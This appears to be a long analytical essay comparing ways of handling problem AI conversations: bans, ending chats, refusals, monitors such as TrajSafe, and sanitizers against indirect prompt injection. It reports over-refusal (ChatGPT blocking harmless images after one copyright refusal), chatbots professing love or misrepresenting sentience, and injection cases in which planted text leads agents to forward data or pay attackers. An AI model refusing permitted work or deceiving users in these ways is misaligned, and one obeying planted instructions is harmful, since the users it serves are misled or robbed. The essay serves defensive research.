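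The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights where it applies. A hosting service that suspends or closes an account over illegal or rule-breaking material must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, whether it used automated tools, the law or contract term at issue and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public, have further duties unless they are small businesses. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions are not binding.

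These duties would fix some of the worst problems with bans. Anthropic's notice to the Argentine firm Belo, for example, did not identify any message or rule. A European firm that received the same notice could argue that the notice fell well short of a clear and specific statement.

But the firm would first have to show that the Act applied. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act's scope, but its overview doesn't list them. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for services that store or spread what users upload, and a private chat between one person and a model doesn't fit that description neatly. A European user banned over an ordinary chat can't tell from the overview whether she is entitled to a statement of reasons.

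### Should a chatbot hang up on a deluded user?

Besides abuse and misuse, another reason to end a conversation is that some people become deluded or dependent over long periods of chatbot use. *Why AI should be able to hang up on you* (O'Donnell, MIT Technology Review, 21 October 2025) argues that chatbots should be able to end such conversations.

One reason to end a conversation is that a chatbot never gets tired. A friend listening to someone's theory about a secret mission would eventually object, change the subject or go to bed, but a chatbot can keep answering all night, and if it tends to agree, each answer may strengthen the belief. The user may not be able to stop, which leaves the provider with the best chance of interrupting, because it can see the conversation and end it.

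Published accounts of harm fit parts of this picture. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 real-world reports, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people. Delusions appeared in 102 of the reports (55%), loss of sleep in 29 and compulsive use of the chatbot in 24. In 75 reports (41%), the user had lost insight, the ability to recognise that something was wrong. The loss of insight matters most for the argument, because a person without it is unlikely to respond to a friendly suggestion to take a break.

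Loss of insight appeared in 60% of the reports from other people but only 22% of the first-hand ones, as one would expect, since people who don't believe they are ill seldom report it. The collection can't show how common such cases are among all users, because only people who had noticed a harm would have described one. It also can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusions or attracted people who were already becoming unwell.

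*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that every participant had encountered a chatbot that professed romantic love or strong friendship, and one that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with these tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may have kept people talking. But the same pattern would appear if the tactics were equally likely at every turn, because longer conversations give them more chances to occur.

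Critics of ending conversations reply that a sudden cutoff can itself do harm. A dependent user may lose a main source of comfort in the middle of a crisis, perhaps at night when nobody else is awake. The cutoff could also reinforce a delusion. Persecutory beliefs appeared in 40 of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, and a user who already believes that hidden enemies want to silence her could easily take a locked chat as proof. She can also move to another chatbot with weaker safeguards.

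The evidence for this reply is thinner. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since it tells Claude not to end chats with people who may be at imminent risk, but a precaution is not evidence that the harm occurs. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), which studies when models choose to leave conversations, cites earlier research on robots that considers the emotional effect of an unwanted exit and ways to improve the end of an interaction. But being annoyed when a robot leaves is very different from losing a chatbot one has confided in for a year. The grief some users have reported after companies withdrew a familiar model is a closer comparison. Settling the dispute would require comparing users who had been cut off by the provider with similar users who had not, and neither side's case rests on such a comparison.

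The effect of ending a chat would depend largely on what the user could do next. Among the 64 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Ending a chat would barely interrupt a habit that old if the user could immediately start another chat. Anthropic's branching feature, which lets a researcher recover a long project, would weaken the interruption further by letting a deluded user return to the message before the ending, with the whole imaginary history in place.

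Clearing the context, as Microsoft did with Bing, would at least interrupt the conversation. But it would also destroy legitimate work whenever the provider wrongly flagged a session, which would happen often. Religious themes appeared in 19 of the 185 reports and conspiracy beliefs in 17, but religious people and thriller writers discuss the same things every day without being ill. They vastly outnumber users with delusions, so most of the users flagged by even an accurate classifier would be healthy, just as most flags for rare kinds of misuse fall on harmless sessions.

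Changing the chatbot's own behaviour is a better-supported place to start. A provider can train a model not to claim that it is conscious or in love with the user, and a developer at turn 140 loses nothing. The provider can also make leaving easier. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites research which found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when people try to end a conversation. For users of those apps, this manipulation is the more urgent problem.

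Changes like these may do little for someone who is already deeply deluded, and some of these people might be better off if the chatbot stopped responding. Claude's conversation-ending feature does not address their situation. A user who has calmly developed a delusion over four months is not abusing the model and may not be at imminent risk of hurting anyone, so the conversation can continue.

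## Refusing one request and carrying on

A soft refusal leaves the rest of the session intact. If the developer's agent declines to write the attack at turn 140, she still has her files, the 139 earlier turns and a model that can go on with other work. She has lost one answer, and rewording the request may get her part of it. A soft refusal therefore destroys much less than hard termination if it affects only that request, though it sometimes affects later ones too.

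### Refusals from a model and from a classifier

When the model itself declines, it can tailor its reply to the session. It can give a reason, offer to review the login code instead, or ask whether the hospital has authorised the test. The developer can respond, and the model may reconsider.

A classifier only stops the exchange. In Anthropic's API, the developer receives a stop signal with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. The developer can't discuss the decision with the classifier and can only change its input.

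Refusals also differ in how much help they contain. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of reply. A direct refusal only declines, an explained refusal adds a reason, and redirection declines but offers related information. Full compliance does what the user asked. Partial compliance gives general information without the details someone would need to act on it, and doesn't mention that anything is missing. A partly compliant reply to the developer might describe how such access flaws usually arise, but include no attack code.

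That list leaves out the clarifying question, which puts off the decision until the user replies. An honest user has to send one extra message. Users can lie, so the answer is most useful when the model can compare it with something else, such as ten hours of ordinary work on the same code.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to answer or refuse requests depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same dangerous information. The developer has the opposite problem, because "write a working attack" sounds malicious even when the purpose is legitimate.

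Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage the model learns from examples that reason through the relevant safety policy and then choose one of three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second stage the model writes its own replies, and each one earns a reward:

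r = h × s

Here h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering something useful instead.

Suppose the policy forbids working attack code. With invented scores, a full attack might get a helpfulness score (h) of 1 and a safety score (s) of 0. The formula multiplies the scores, so any reply with s = 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the flaw and suggests a harmless check of the ward permissions might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would push the model towards this last reply.

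The formula is less strict about borderline replies. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the careful explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but that is true only if the graders give borderline violations low enough scores.

OpenAI also changed the policy. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that closely resembled a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, refusal depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model still refuses a user who states a harmful purpose, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

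To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had an automated grader score four replies to each. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and about as safe as the other version when the purpose was plainly benign or malicious. On a four-point helpfulness scale, its safe replies scored slightly higher for benign and unclear requests and more than one point higher for malicious ones.

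The model may have made that last gain without helping criminals. The scale gives a flat refusal 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more informatively.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%. The gaps between GPT-5 and o3 were similar, but those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison of the two versions is better evidence for the method.

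GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Later work also emphasizes constructive replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers replies towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model answers or refuses.

Partial help allows work to continue in a long session. But the graders scored single replies, so these results can't show whether a patient user could combine several safe partial answers into something dangerous.

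### How people react to a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States and showed each of them eight questions with prepared chatbot replies. For each question, participants imagined having a given motive, either benign or malicious. They rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

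| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. The low ratings for direct refusals fit an earlier finding by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, that brief denials were more frustrating and seemed less useful than informative ones. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

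The questions probably exaggerate the downside of refusing. They were deliberately neutral, such as how vaccines work or the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing to answer them looks absurd whatever motive the participant has in mind, whereas people would be less surprised by a refusal to write attack code.

The transparency ratings are the most worrying part of the table. Participants rated partial compliance as the most transparent way to refuse, although by definition it hides the refusal, because they couldn't see what the reply left out. Redirection, in which the model says that it is declining, scored much lower on satisfaction, so people may like partial compliance partly because it conceals the refusal. A developer who doesn't know that her answer is incomplete might run the wrong test and conclude that the hospital's login is secure. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 openly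 declines to provide the dangerous details and then lists what it can do instead, which is safer for someone who will act on the answer.

People who use a chatbot for months may come to resent hidden refusals. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations, and interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could recognise them. She called soft ones "camouflage" that "pollutes the voice" she relied on for support. Another user told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt watched, and wished it had checked what he meant.

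Several of the professionals held similar views. One said that if a patient asked where to find methamphetamine, she would ask what the patient was seeking from it. Another said that clinicians assess suicidal thoughts in steps, asking about a plan and then about the means to carry it out, and becoming more concerned with each answer. These are the views of a small, self-selected group, and no experiment described here, including the one by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, measured how users respond to clarifying questions.

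A long session can also expose the user to repeated refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies from a simulated AI system. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

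The system refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so the results may not apply to safety refusals. It also gave only two stock reasons, so participants who saw four refusals read each one twice. Perhaps people tire of repeated wording rather than of explanations. That would fit *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which describes refusals repeated word for word as an "interactional dead end", where the user either escalates or leaves.

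The refusals did not lower participants' satisfaction with the other answers. But participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A provider that tuned its refusals only to please users would therefore end up with a worse system.

### The Violation State

In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) found a case in which a refusal continued beyond the reply, whereas all of the studies above treat a refusal as ending there.

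On 14 November 2025, DeVilling ran 40 sessions by hand in the ChatGPT web app, which identified its model as GPT-5.1. In 30 of them he uploaded a watermarked property listing photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT rightly refused. It also refused when he then asked for a clean recreation of the room that did not copy the photograph, an alternative it had sometimes offered unprompted in earlier trials.

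After this opening he sent five harmless requests, always in the same order. The first four were for images of a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, an abstract pattern in blue and gold, and a coffee cup on a table. The fifth was for a short Python program to calculate mortgage payments. In the other ten sessions, the controls, he sent the same five requests without uploading anything.

ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests in the sessions that began with the photograph, and none of the 40 in the controls. In 26 of the 30 sessions it refused all four images. It wrote the Python program every time, so whatever had changed affected only images.

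Similarity to the photograph can't explain the pattern, because ChatGPT refused the request for a coffee cup in all 30 sessions. A filter might mistake a kitchen or a bedroom for another attempt to copy the listing, but not a coffee cup. In 13 sessions ChatGPT told DeVilling that earlier requests were causing the block. These remarks are weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model can give a plausible explanation without any information about why a separate filter intervened.

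DeVilling suggests two mechanisms. The app may set a flag after a copyright violation and then block every image in that conversation, which would explain why the refusals were so consistent. Or the image filter may reread the whole history each time and react to the old photograph, which would explain why four requests got through.

The refusals did not fade during the sessions, the longest of which lasted about nine minutes after the first request. They also resumed after pauses in image generation caused by a usage limit, when ChatGPT refused 47 of 48 attempts. The only remedy DeVilling saw was starting a new chat. Someone with a long project in the old chat would therefore have to give up images or leave the accumulated context behind.

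The difference between 116 of 120 and 0 of 40 is far too large to be due to chance, but the experiment covers one interface on one day, and one person ran every session and classified every result. The evidence on timing is weaker. DeVilling sorted all 120 attempts by elapsed time, but he also reports that he did not record timing systematically in the first 20 sessions, and the refusals in his time bands add up to 117, not 116.

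A more important gap is that the controls contained neither a refusal nor a photograph, so we can't tell from the experiment which one caused the later refusals. A third group, in which the user uploaded the same photograph and asked only how many windows the room had, would help separate the two. If the photograph is the cause, deleting it might end the refusals and save the conversation. DeVilling didn't test this, or try telling ChatGPT to disregard the photograph.

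### When software clears the whole history

Anthropic documents that refusals from its classifiers persist until the customer rewords the refused turn, removes it or clears the history. At turn 140, rewording the request loses nothing, removing it loses one turn, and clearing the history loses all 140. Anthropic's sample code clears the history. When a refusal arrives, it replaces the list of messages with an empty one and prints a notice that the conversation has been reset. The same page recommends automating such resets.

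This is harmless in a short example program because the list is nearly empty. But suppose the company behind the developer's coding tool had copied the sample. One flag would then erase everything the model was working from, though nobody had decided to end the ten-hour session. Her code would still be on her disk, but the reason the allergy module has to load before the prescriptions module would be lost unless the tool had saved the messages elsewhere. The tool would have turned a soft refusal from Anthropic's classifier into something close to hard termination.

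The company might not notice a refusal, because Anthropic delivers it as a successful response rather than an error, and a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic warns developers about this and advises them to track refusals separately. It also suggests having another model answer the request instead of only resetting the context.

A more careful program would save a copy of the history and then remove only the newest turn. That works if the newest turn triggered the refusal. If the trigger is an old log file from turn 12, the next request will fail too, and a policy category doesn't identify which turn to remove. Removing an early turn can also make the model lose its encrypted reasoning from later turns. Losing one log file and some reasoning is still far better than losing the session.

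### TrajSafe

A classifier that rereads the history can penalize the present request for something earlier in the session. A safety system could instead use the history to choose a proportionate response to the present request. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces a monitor called TrajSafe that works this way.

TrajSafe is a small language model that sits between the user and the assistant. When the user sends a message, TrajSafe reads it together with the conversation so far, including its own earlier advice. It then predicts where the conversation is heading and chooses one of twelve actions. If it intervenes, it writes an instruction that the user doesn't see, and the software adds this to the assistant's context before the assistant replies. TrajSafe chooses again on the next turn.

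The twelve actions fall into five families:

- **Engage:** let the assistant answer normally, or have it add a safety note.
- **Probe:** ask what the request means, whether the user has authorisation, or where the conversation is going.
- **Shape:** answer in more general terms, give only the safe part, or explain a risk without explaining how to exploit it.
- **Divert:** suggest a safer goal, pass the request to a specialist, or refuse while offering related help.
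- **Hard refuse:** decline briefly and offer nothing else.

In one of the test conversations, a simulated parent wanted to hide monitoring software on a 16-year-old's phone. The monitor intervened, and the assistant refused and offered open alternatives. The parent then asked about legitimate parental controls, and the monitor let the assistant answer. In the third turn, the parent asked about secret interception again, and the assistant refused again. It answered the last two questions normally, which were about discussing online safety with the teenager and about monitoring apps the teenager would know of. Unlike in DeVilling's coffee cup case, the refusals did not stop the assistant from answering the other three questions.

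Guo and colleagues trained the monitor on examples, then with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depended on how harmless the conversation turned out to be, and half on how sparingly the monitor intervened. In a harmless conversation, the monitor got full marks for the second half only if it never intervened. In a harmful one, it got full marks for intervening once or twice and lost marks for intervening more often or not at all.

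The tests of TrajSafe used 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios, with another language model playing the user. In the harmful ones, the user split a dangerous goal into several innocent-looking steps. GPT-5-mini gave no harmful help when the whole goal came in a single request, but it gave harmful help in 14% of the conversations that split the goal up. The table compares TrajSafe with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that here checked only the user's messages, and with a monitor that had instructions but no special training.

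| Assistant and safeguard | Harmful help in harmful conversations | Needless refusal in harmless conversations | Turns with intervention, harmful | Turns with intervention, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 86% | 9% | – | – |
| with gpt-oss-safeguard | 30% | 55% | 76% | 23% |
| with untrained monitor | 55% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| with TrajSafe | 10% | 12% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 14% | 12% | – | – |
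| with gpt-oss-safeguard | 6% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| with untrained monitor | 10% | 27% | 95% | 96% |
| with TrajSafe | 0.8% | 15% | 27% | 5% |

With GPT-5-mini, TrajSafe reduced the number of conversations with harmful help from 19 to 1, while the number of harmless conversations with a needless refusal rose from 18 to 22. The classifier could read the same history at every turn, so access to the conversation doesn't explain its worse result. When it flagged something, the software inserted a standard warning, to which the assistant apparently often responded by refusing. TrajSafe instead gave instructions specific to the request.

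The harmless scenarios came from requests chosen because they look risky, so ordinary users should get fewer needless refusals than the table shows. But the monitor also intervened on 13% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, when Llama was the assistant. Like the retries in auto mode, these false alarms did little harm. Llama's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.3%, mostly in law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes mistook an exam question for one from a real patient.

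In a harmless conversation, the reward gives a polite question about authorisation the same penalty as a hard refusal. This is a flaw for anyone who wants a monitor to ask before it refuses, because the training discourages it from asking an honest developer the question that could clear up the doubt. A smaller penalty for questions than for refusals would be easy to test.

TrajSafe also did well on scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark not used in its training. It cut the share of conversations in which Llama gave harmful help from 73% to 15%, while the best classifier cut it to 33%. TrajSafe increased the time per turn by about a third, and the classifier increased it by 90%. But language models played all the users, another model judged the harm, and the planned conversations averaged about four steps. A real attacker could study the monitor and adapt to it. By turn 140, the monitor would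 also have a far longer history to read and would have had many more chances to make a mistake.

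## Removing or rewriting only the offending part

A refusal at turn 140 leaves the developer without an answer, even if only one line of her message caused the problem. Partial redaction removes or rewrites that line and lets the rest through. It does very little damage if the software finds the right line and the rest still makes sense. The software can redact the user's messages, the text the model is writing, text it has already shown, or content an agent fetches from files, emails and web pages.

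### Cutting the user's input

Suppose the developer pastes 400 lines of server log into a message, and one line contains a patient's phone number. A redacting filter would replace the number with a marker such as "phone number removed" and send everything else to the model. She would lose almost nothing, and both she and the model could see from the marker what had been removed.

Many filters act on the whole message instead. Microsoft says that when Azure's content filter classifies a prompt as inappropriate, the customer's program receives an error. The user still has the text, so she can edit it and try again, but she may have to find the offending line herself.

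Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a post on a Microsoft help site, Rehman (2025) complained that the default filters occasionally blocked or modified phone numbers and other personal data his bots needed. Transcripts went missing from emails, and text messages contained incorrect or default values. This is one customer's account. According to Microsoft's documentation, the filter returns an error rather than editing the text, so his own software may have filled in the default values. In either case, the damage appeared several steps after the filter acted, which made it hard to trace.

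### Stopping an answer halfway

A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it can hold back each stretch of text until the check is complete. This keeps the user from seeing anything the filter removes, but it slows the reply. Microsoft also developed an asynchronous filter, which shows the text immediately and checks it afterwards, so the user may see offending text before the filter catches it.

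If the asynchronous filter finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag the violation within about 1,000 characters, so a user could read more than 150 words past the offending text. The customer's program receives a code identifying the content filter as the reason for the stop, and the customer pays for the tokens generated up to then. The user sees an explanation only if the customer wrote the program to show one. If the filter flags protected material after the user has received it, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims may not cover that material.

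Some checks can locate the exact passage at fault but, depending on a setting, block the whole answer instead. One of Microsoft's filters looks for claims that the source documents don't support. In one mode, it returns the start and end positions of the unsupported passage, which the customer's program could cut or highlight. In the other, according to Microsoft, it blocks the completion.

Anthropic advises discarding a half-finished answer, which makes sense for code, where the first half of a database change may delete a column that the second half would have recreated. But if the customer has arranged for another model to take over and is streaming the reply, Anthropic treats the text already received as valid, and the second model continues from it. On the next turn, the customer's software must keep that text but drop the first model's reasoning and any requests for the customer's own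 tools from before the handoff. Without streaming, the API omits the partial answer and the second model starts over.

### Deleting an answer already on screen

Some chatbots have removed answers after users began reading them. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a transcript of his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. At one point the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts. The list then vanished, and a message appeared saying that the chatbot did not know how to discuss the topic. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek began answering politically sensitive questions, then replaced its answers with a suggestion to talk about something else.

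In both cases, the conversation stayed open, but the replacement message did not explain what the software had removed or why. The user could not restore the answer, and unless she had taken a screenshot, she had only her memory of it.

Retraction gives weak protection against someone who wants the harmful text, because he can record his screen. An honest user who expected the answer to stay is the most likely to lose something. Deleting the text can still prevent others from finding it later, and if the software also deletes it from the context, the model can't build on it. But deletion doesn't undo anything that happened in the meantime. If the developer's agent had already written flagged code to disk, removing the code from the chat would leave the file unchanged.

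### Rewriting an answer with CR4T

A system can also repair an answer before the user sees it. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a system, *CR4T* (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers), for teenagers, who may ask a chatbot about drugs, sex or self-harm and get either a dangerous answer or a refusal that leaves them with no help.

CR4T first sorts the teenager's question into one of five domains, such as substance use or self-harm. The underlying model writes an answer, and two detectors check whether it is unsafe and whether it is a refusal. If it is neither, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, CR4T rewrites it using the domain's rules for what to remove and what to add. For self-harm, the rewrite removes methods and dosages, acknowledges the teenager's distress and encourages them to seek support. For substance use, it removes advice on obtaining or hiding drugs and adds health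 information without passing judgement.

An and colleagues gave 513 prompts to four small and medium-sized models, which produced 2,052 answers. Of these, 262 were either unsafe or refusals, and about nine in ten of the 262 were refusals. The researchers then compared targeted rewriting, which changes only the flagged answers, with universal rewriting, which changes every answer.

| Treatment | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
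|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 (1.2%) | 239 (11.7%) |
| Universal rewriting | 15 (0.7%) | 187 (9.1%) |
| Targeted rewriting | 8 (0.4%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Rewriting every answer did worse on both counts because it damaged answers that had been acceptable. Refusals rose from 17% to 25% with Llama 3.1 and from 0.4% to 6% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose unsafe answers also rose slightly. An and colleagues suggest that models inclined to refuse are resistant to rewriting, but gpt-oss-20b had refused only two of the 513 prompts before rewriting. A simpler explanation is that each extra pass gives the software another chance to make a mistake.

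Targeted rewriting left the 1,790 acceptable answers alone and repaired 177 of the 262 others, but the results varied widely between models. It repaired 95 of 99 answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 31 of 91 from Llama 3.1. A classifier counted the unsafe answers and two language models scored the quality of the rewrites, so the study can't show how teenagers would react. The study also doesn't describe any notice telling teenagers that they are reading a rewritten answer.

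### Dropping or cleaning what an agent fetches

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, a document or a web page, and an agent that reads it may obey it. Ordinary chats mostly avoid this danger. A safeguard that responds by ending the session harms the user, who is the attacker's target and has done nothing wrong.

A detector checks each piece of fetched text for planted instructions. If it finds any, it aborts the agent's run and leaves the user's task unfinished. A sanitizer removes the planted instructions and passes the rest of the text to the agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a sanitizer in which a language model receives the user's task and the fetched text, removes anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task, and returns the rest in the same format with a short explanation.

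Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Safeguard | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 61% | 34% |
| Detector | 41% | 32% | 14% |
| Sanitizer | 68% | 68% | 0.01% |

Under attack, the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with the sanitizer as with the detector, and almost no attacks succeeded. The detector did most of its damage through false positives. It halved the number of completed tasks even when nobody was attacking.

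The sanitizer also reduced task completion from 83% to 68% when there were no attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the sanitizer, and attributed seven of the failures to the agent's mistakes and two to missing text. The agent's mistakes don't fully explain the failures, because the same agent did better on those tasks when it read the original text.

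The figures in the table imply that a sanitizer would increase the number of tasks completed only if more than about two-thirds of jobs contained an attack. Few users face attacks that often, so the main reason to clean fetched text is to prevent theft and sabotage. Cleaning the text rather than dropping it lets the user keep working.

The researchers also tested a filter that removed unnecessary private details from the agent's outgoing requests to its tools. Successful attacks fell from 34% to 13%, but task completion when there were no attacks also fell, to 70%, because the filter sometimes removed details needed for the task.

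### Flaws in the benchmark

AgentDojo made attacks look more disruptive than they were. In some tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed. In one task, the agent had to pay a bill, but the attack overwrote the amount and the account number, so no agent could have paid it. Some of the scoring was also too strict. In a task to send one message, the agent failed if the recipient received two, even if one was exactly right.

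After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these faults, the undefended agent completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%. With the sanitizer it completed 73%, and with the detector 40%. Cleaning still preserved much more of the agent's work than dropping, but the sanitizer's advantage over no safeguard almost disappeared. The sanitizer still reduced the attack success rate from 34% to about 0.01%.

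The standard attacks were also weak. None of them succeeded against the sanitizer in the workplace chat tasks, but 30% of attacks that adapted to the defence did. A sanitizer can therefore reduce the risk from fetched text, but it doesn't make the text safe enough to justify giving an agent access to a bank account.

### Removing only the words addressed to an AI

A general-purpose language model used as a sanitizer may obey the instruction it is supposed to remove. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a much smaller model, trained to label words, that can't follow instructions. It marks each token in the fetched text that is part of an instruction to an AI system, and the software deletes the marked tokens.

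CommandSans applies an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain commands, so it doesn't try to judge whether an instruction is malicious. Das and colleagues illustrate this with a letter that asks John to post his application and make a payment, then tells an email assistant to forward bank statements. CommandSans should keep the requests to John and remove the instruction to the assistant. If it removes text by mistake, the agent loses some words but can carry on.

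On AgentDojo, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 69% of tasks without attacks and 47% under attack, and 35% of attacks succeeded. With the stronger of two versions of CommandSans, the agent completed 77% without attacks and 64% under attack, and 3.5% of attacks succeeded. The detector that Das and colleagues used for comparison stopped every attack, but the agent using it completed only 7% of tasks without attacks.

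This detector did far more damage than the one in the earlier comparison, so some of the contrast between dropping and cleaning depends on the detector. One that rarely flagged harmless text would interrupt far fewer jobs. Das and colleagues also trained a sanitizer to remove only text that looked malicious. With it, GPT-4o completed 79% of tasks when not under attack, but 22% of attacks succeeded. Cutting text instead of aborting seems to have preserved the work, and removing all instructions to an AI, rather than only the suspicious ones, seems to have improved safety.

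Newer models gained less from CommandSans. Only 5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and CommandSans cut that to 0.7%. Without attacks, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 89% to 85%, a difference of four tasks out of 97, which could be chance. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that another filter of this kind came closer than rival defences to stopping every attack without harming the agent's work.

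### Results from 2026

By November 2026, researchers were combining sanitizers with other checks. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules rather than a model to find planted instructions. It replaces what it finds with a placeholder and keeps the removed text as evidence. A separate check examines where the agent is about to send money or information. It normally allows a recipient whom the user named or who appears in a structured field, such as an email's sender field.

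The text that the sanitizer removes helps with borderline cases. A language model can approve some actions that the destination check has refused, but it doesn't review any action whose recipient appears in the removed text. In a trial without the sanitizer, the model approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the sanitizer, the account number was in the removed text, so the model did not review the payment.

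Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on three small models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the averages.

| Safeguard | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 42% | 31% |
| Detector | 33% | 23% | 6% |
| SPILLWAY | 52% | 47% | 0% |

The detector again reduced task completion far more than the system that cleaned the text did. On one model, adding the sanitizer to the destination check raised completion under attack by about ten percentage points in both the chat and travel tasks. An agent that has read a planted instruction may keep trying to carry it out, even if the software blocks every attempt, and never finish the user's job.

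One of the sanitizer's rules matches the exact template that AgentDojo uses for its standard attack, which makes the zero less impressive. But the destination check doesn't depend on that rule, and when Lim and colleagues tested the check alone on one model, it stopped every such attack. SPILLWAY also resisted attacks from other sources, with an average success rate below 1% for one attack generator, but none of those attacks had been adapted to SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY also doesn't check whether a message to a legitimate recipient contains something harmful.

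In a much smaller test from the same month, Singh and Srinivasa (2026, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*) ran three AgentDojo banking tasks with and without a scanner that could withhold suspicious text. Each condition had 12 runs, half of them with attacks. The scanner checked 26 results from the agent's tools, including eight with planted instructions, and let all of them through. Every outcome was the same as without the scanner. In the four attacked runs where the agent read the planted text, it sent simulated money to the attacker.

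The scanner never flagged anything, so the test didn't measure whether removing text works. It does show that precise removal is useless when the scanner misses the offending text. In a separate check, the same scanner had caught all three blatant examples but only one of five examples closer to the real attacks.

### Lost meaning, silent edits and missing originals

Even an accurate cut can change the meaning of the remaining text. Suppose a file in the hospital's code contains the line "AI agents must never run this script on the live database". CommandSans is designed to remove this line because it is an instruction to an AI system. The agent would still see the script, but not the warning. Many software projects contain instructions for coding agents, so a sanitizer needs a list of trusted files to leave alone. The list must be strict, since an attacker who could edit a trusted file could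 get an instruction past the sanitizer.

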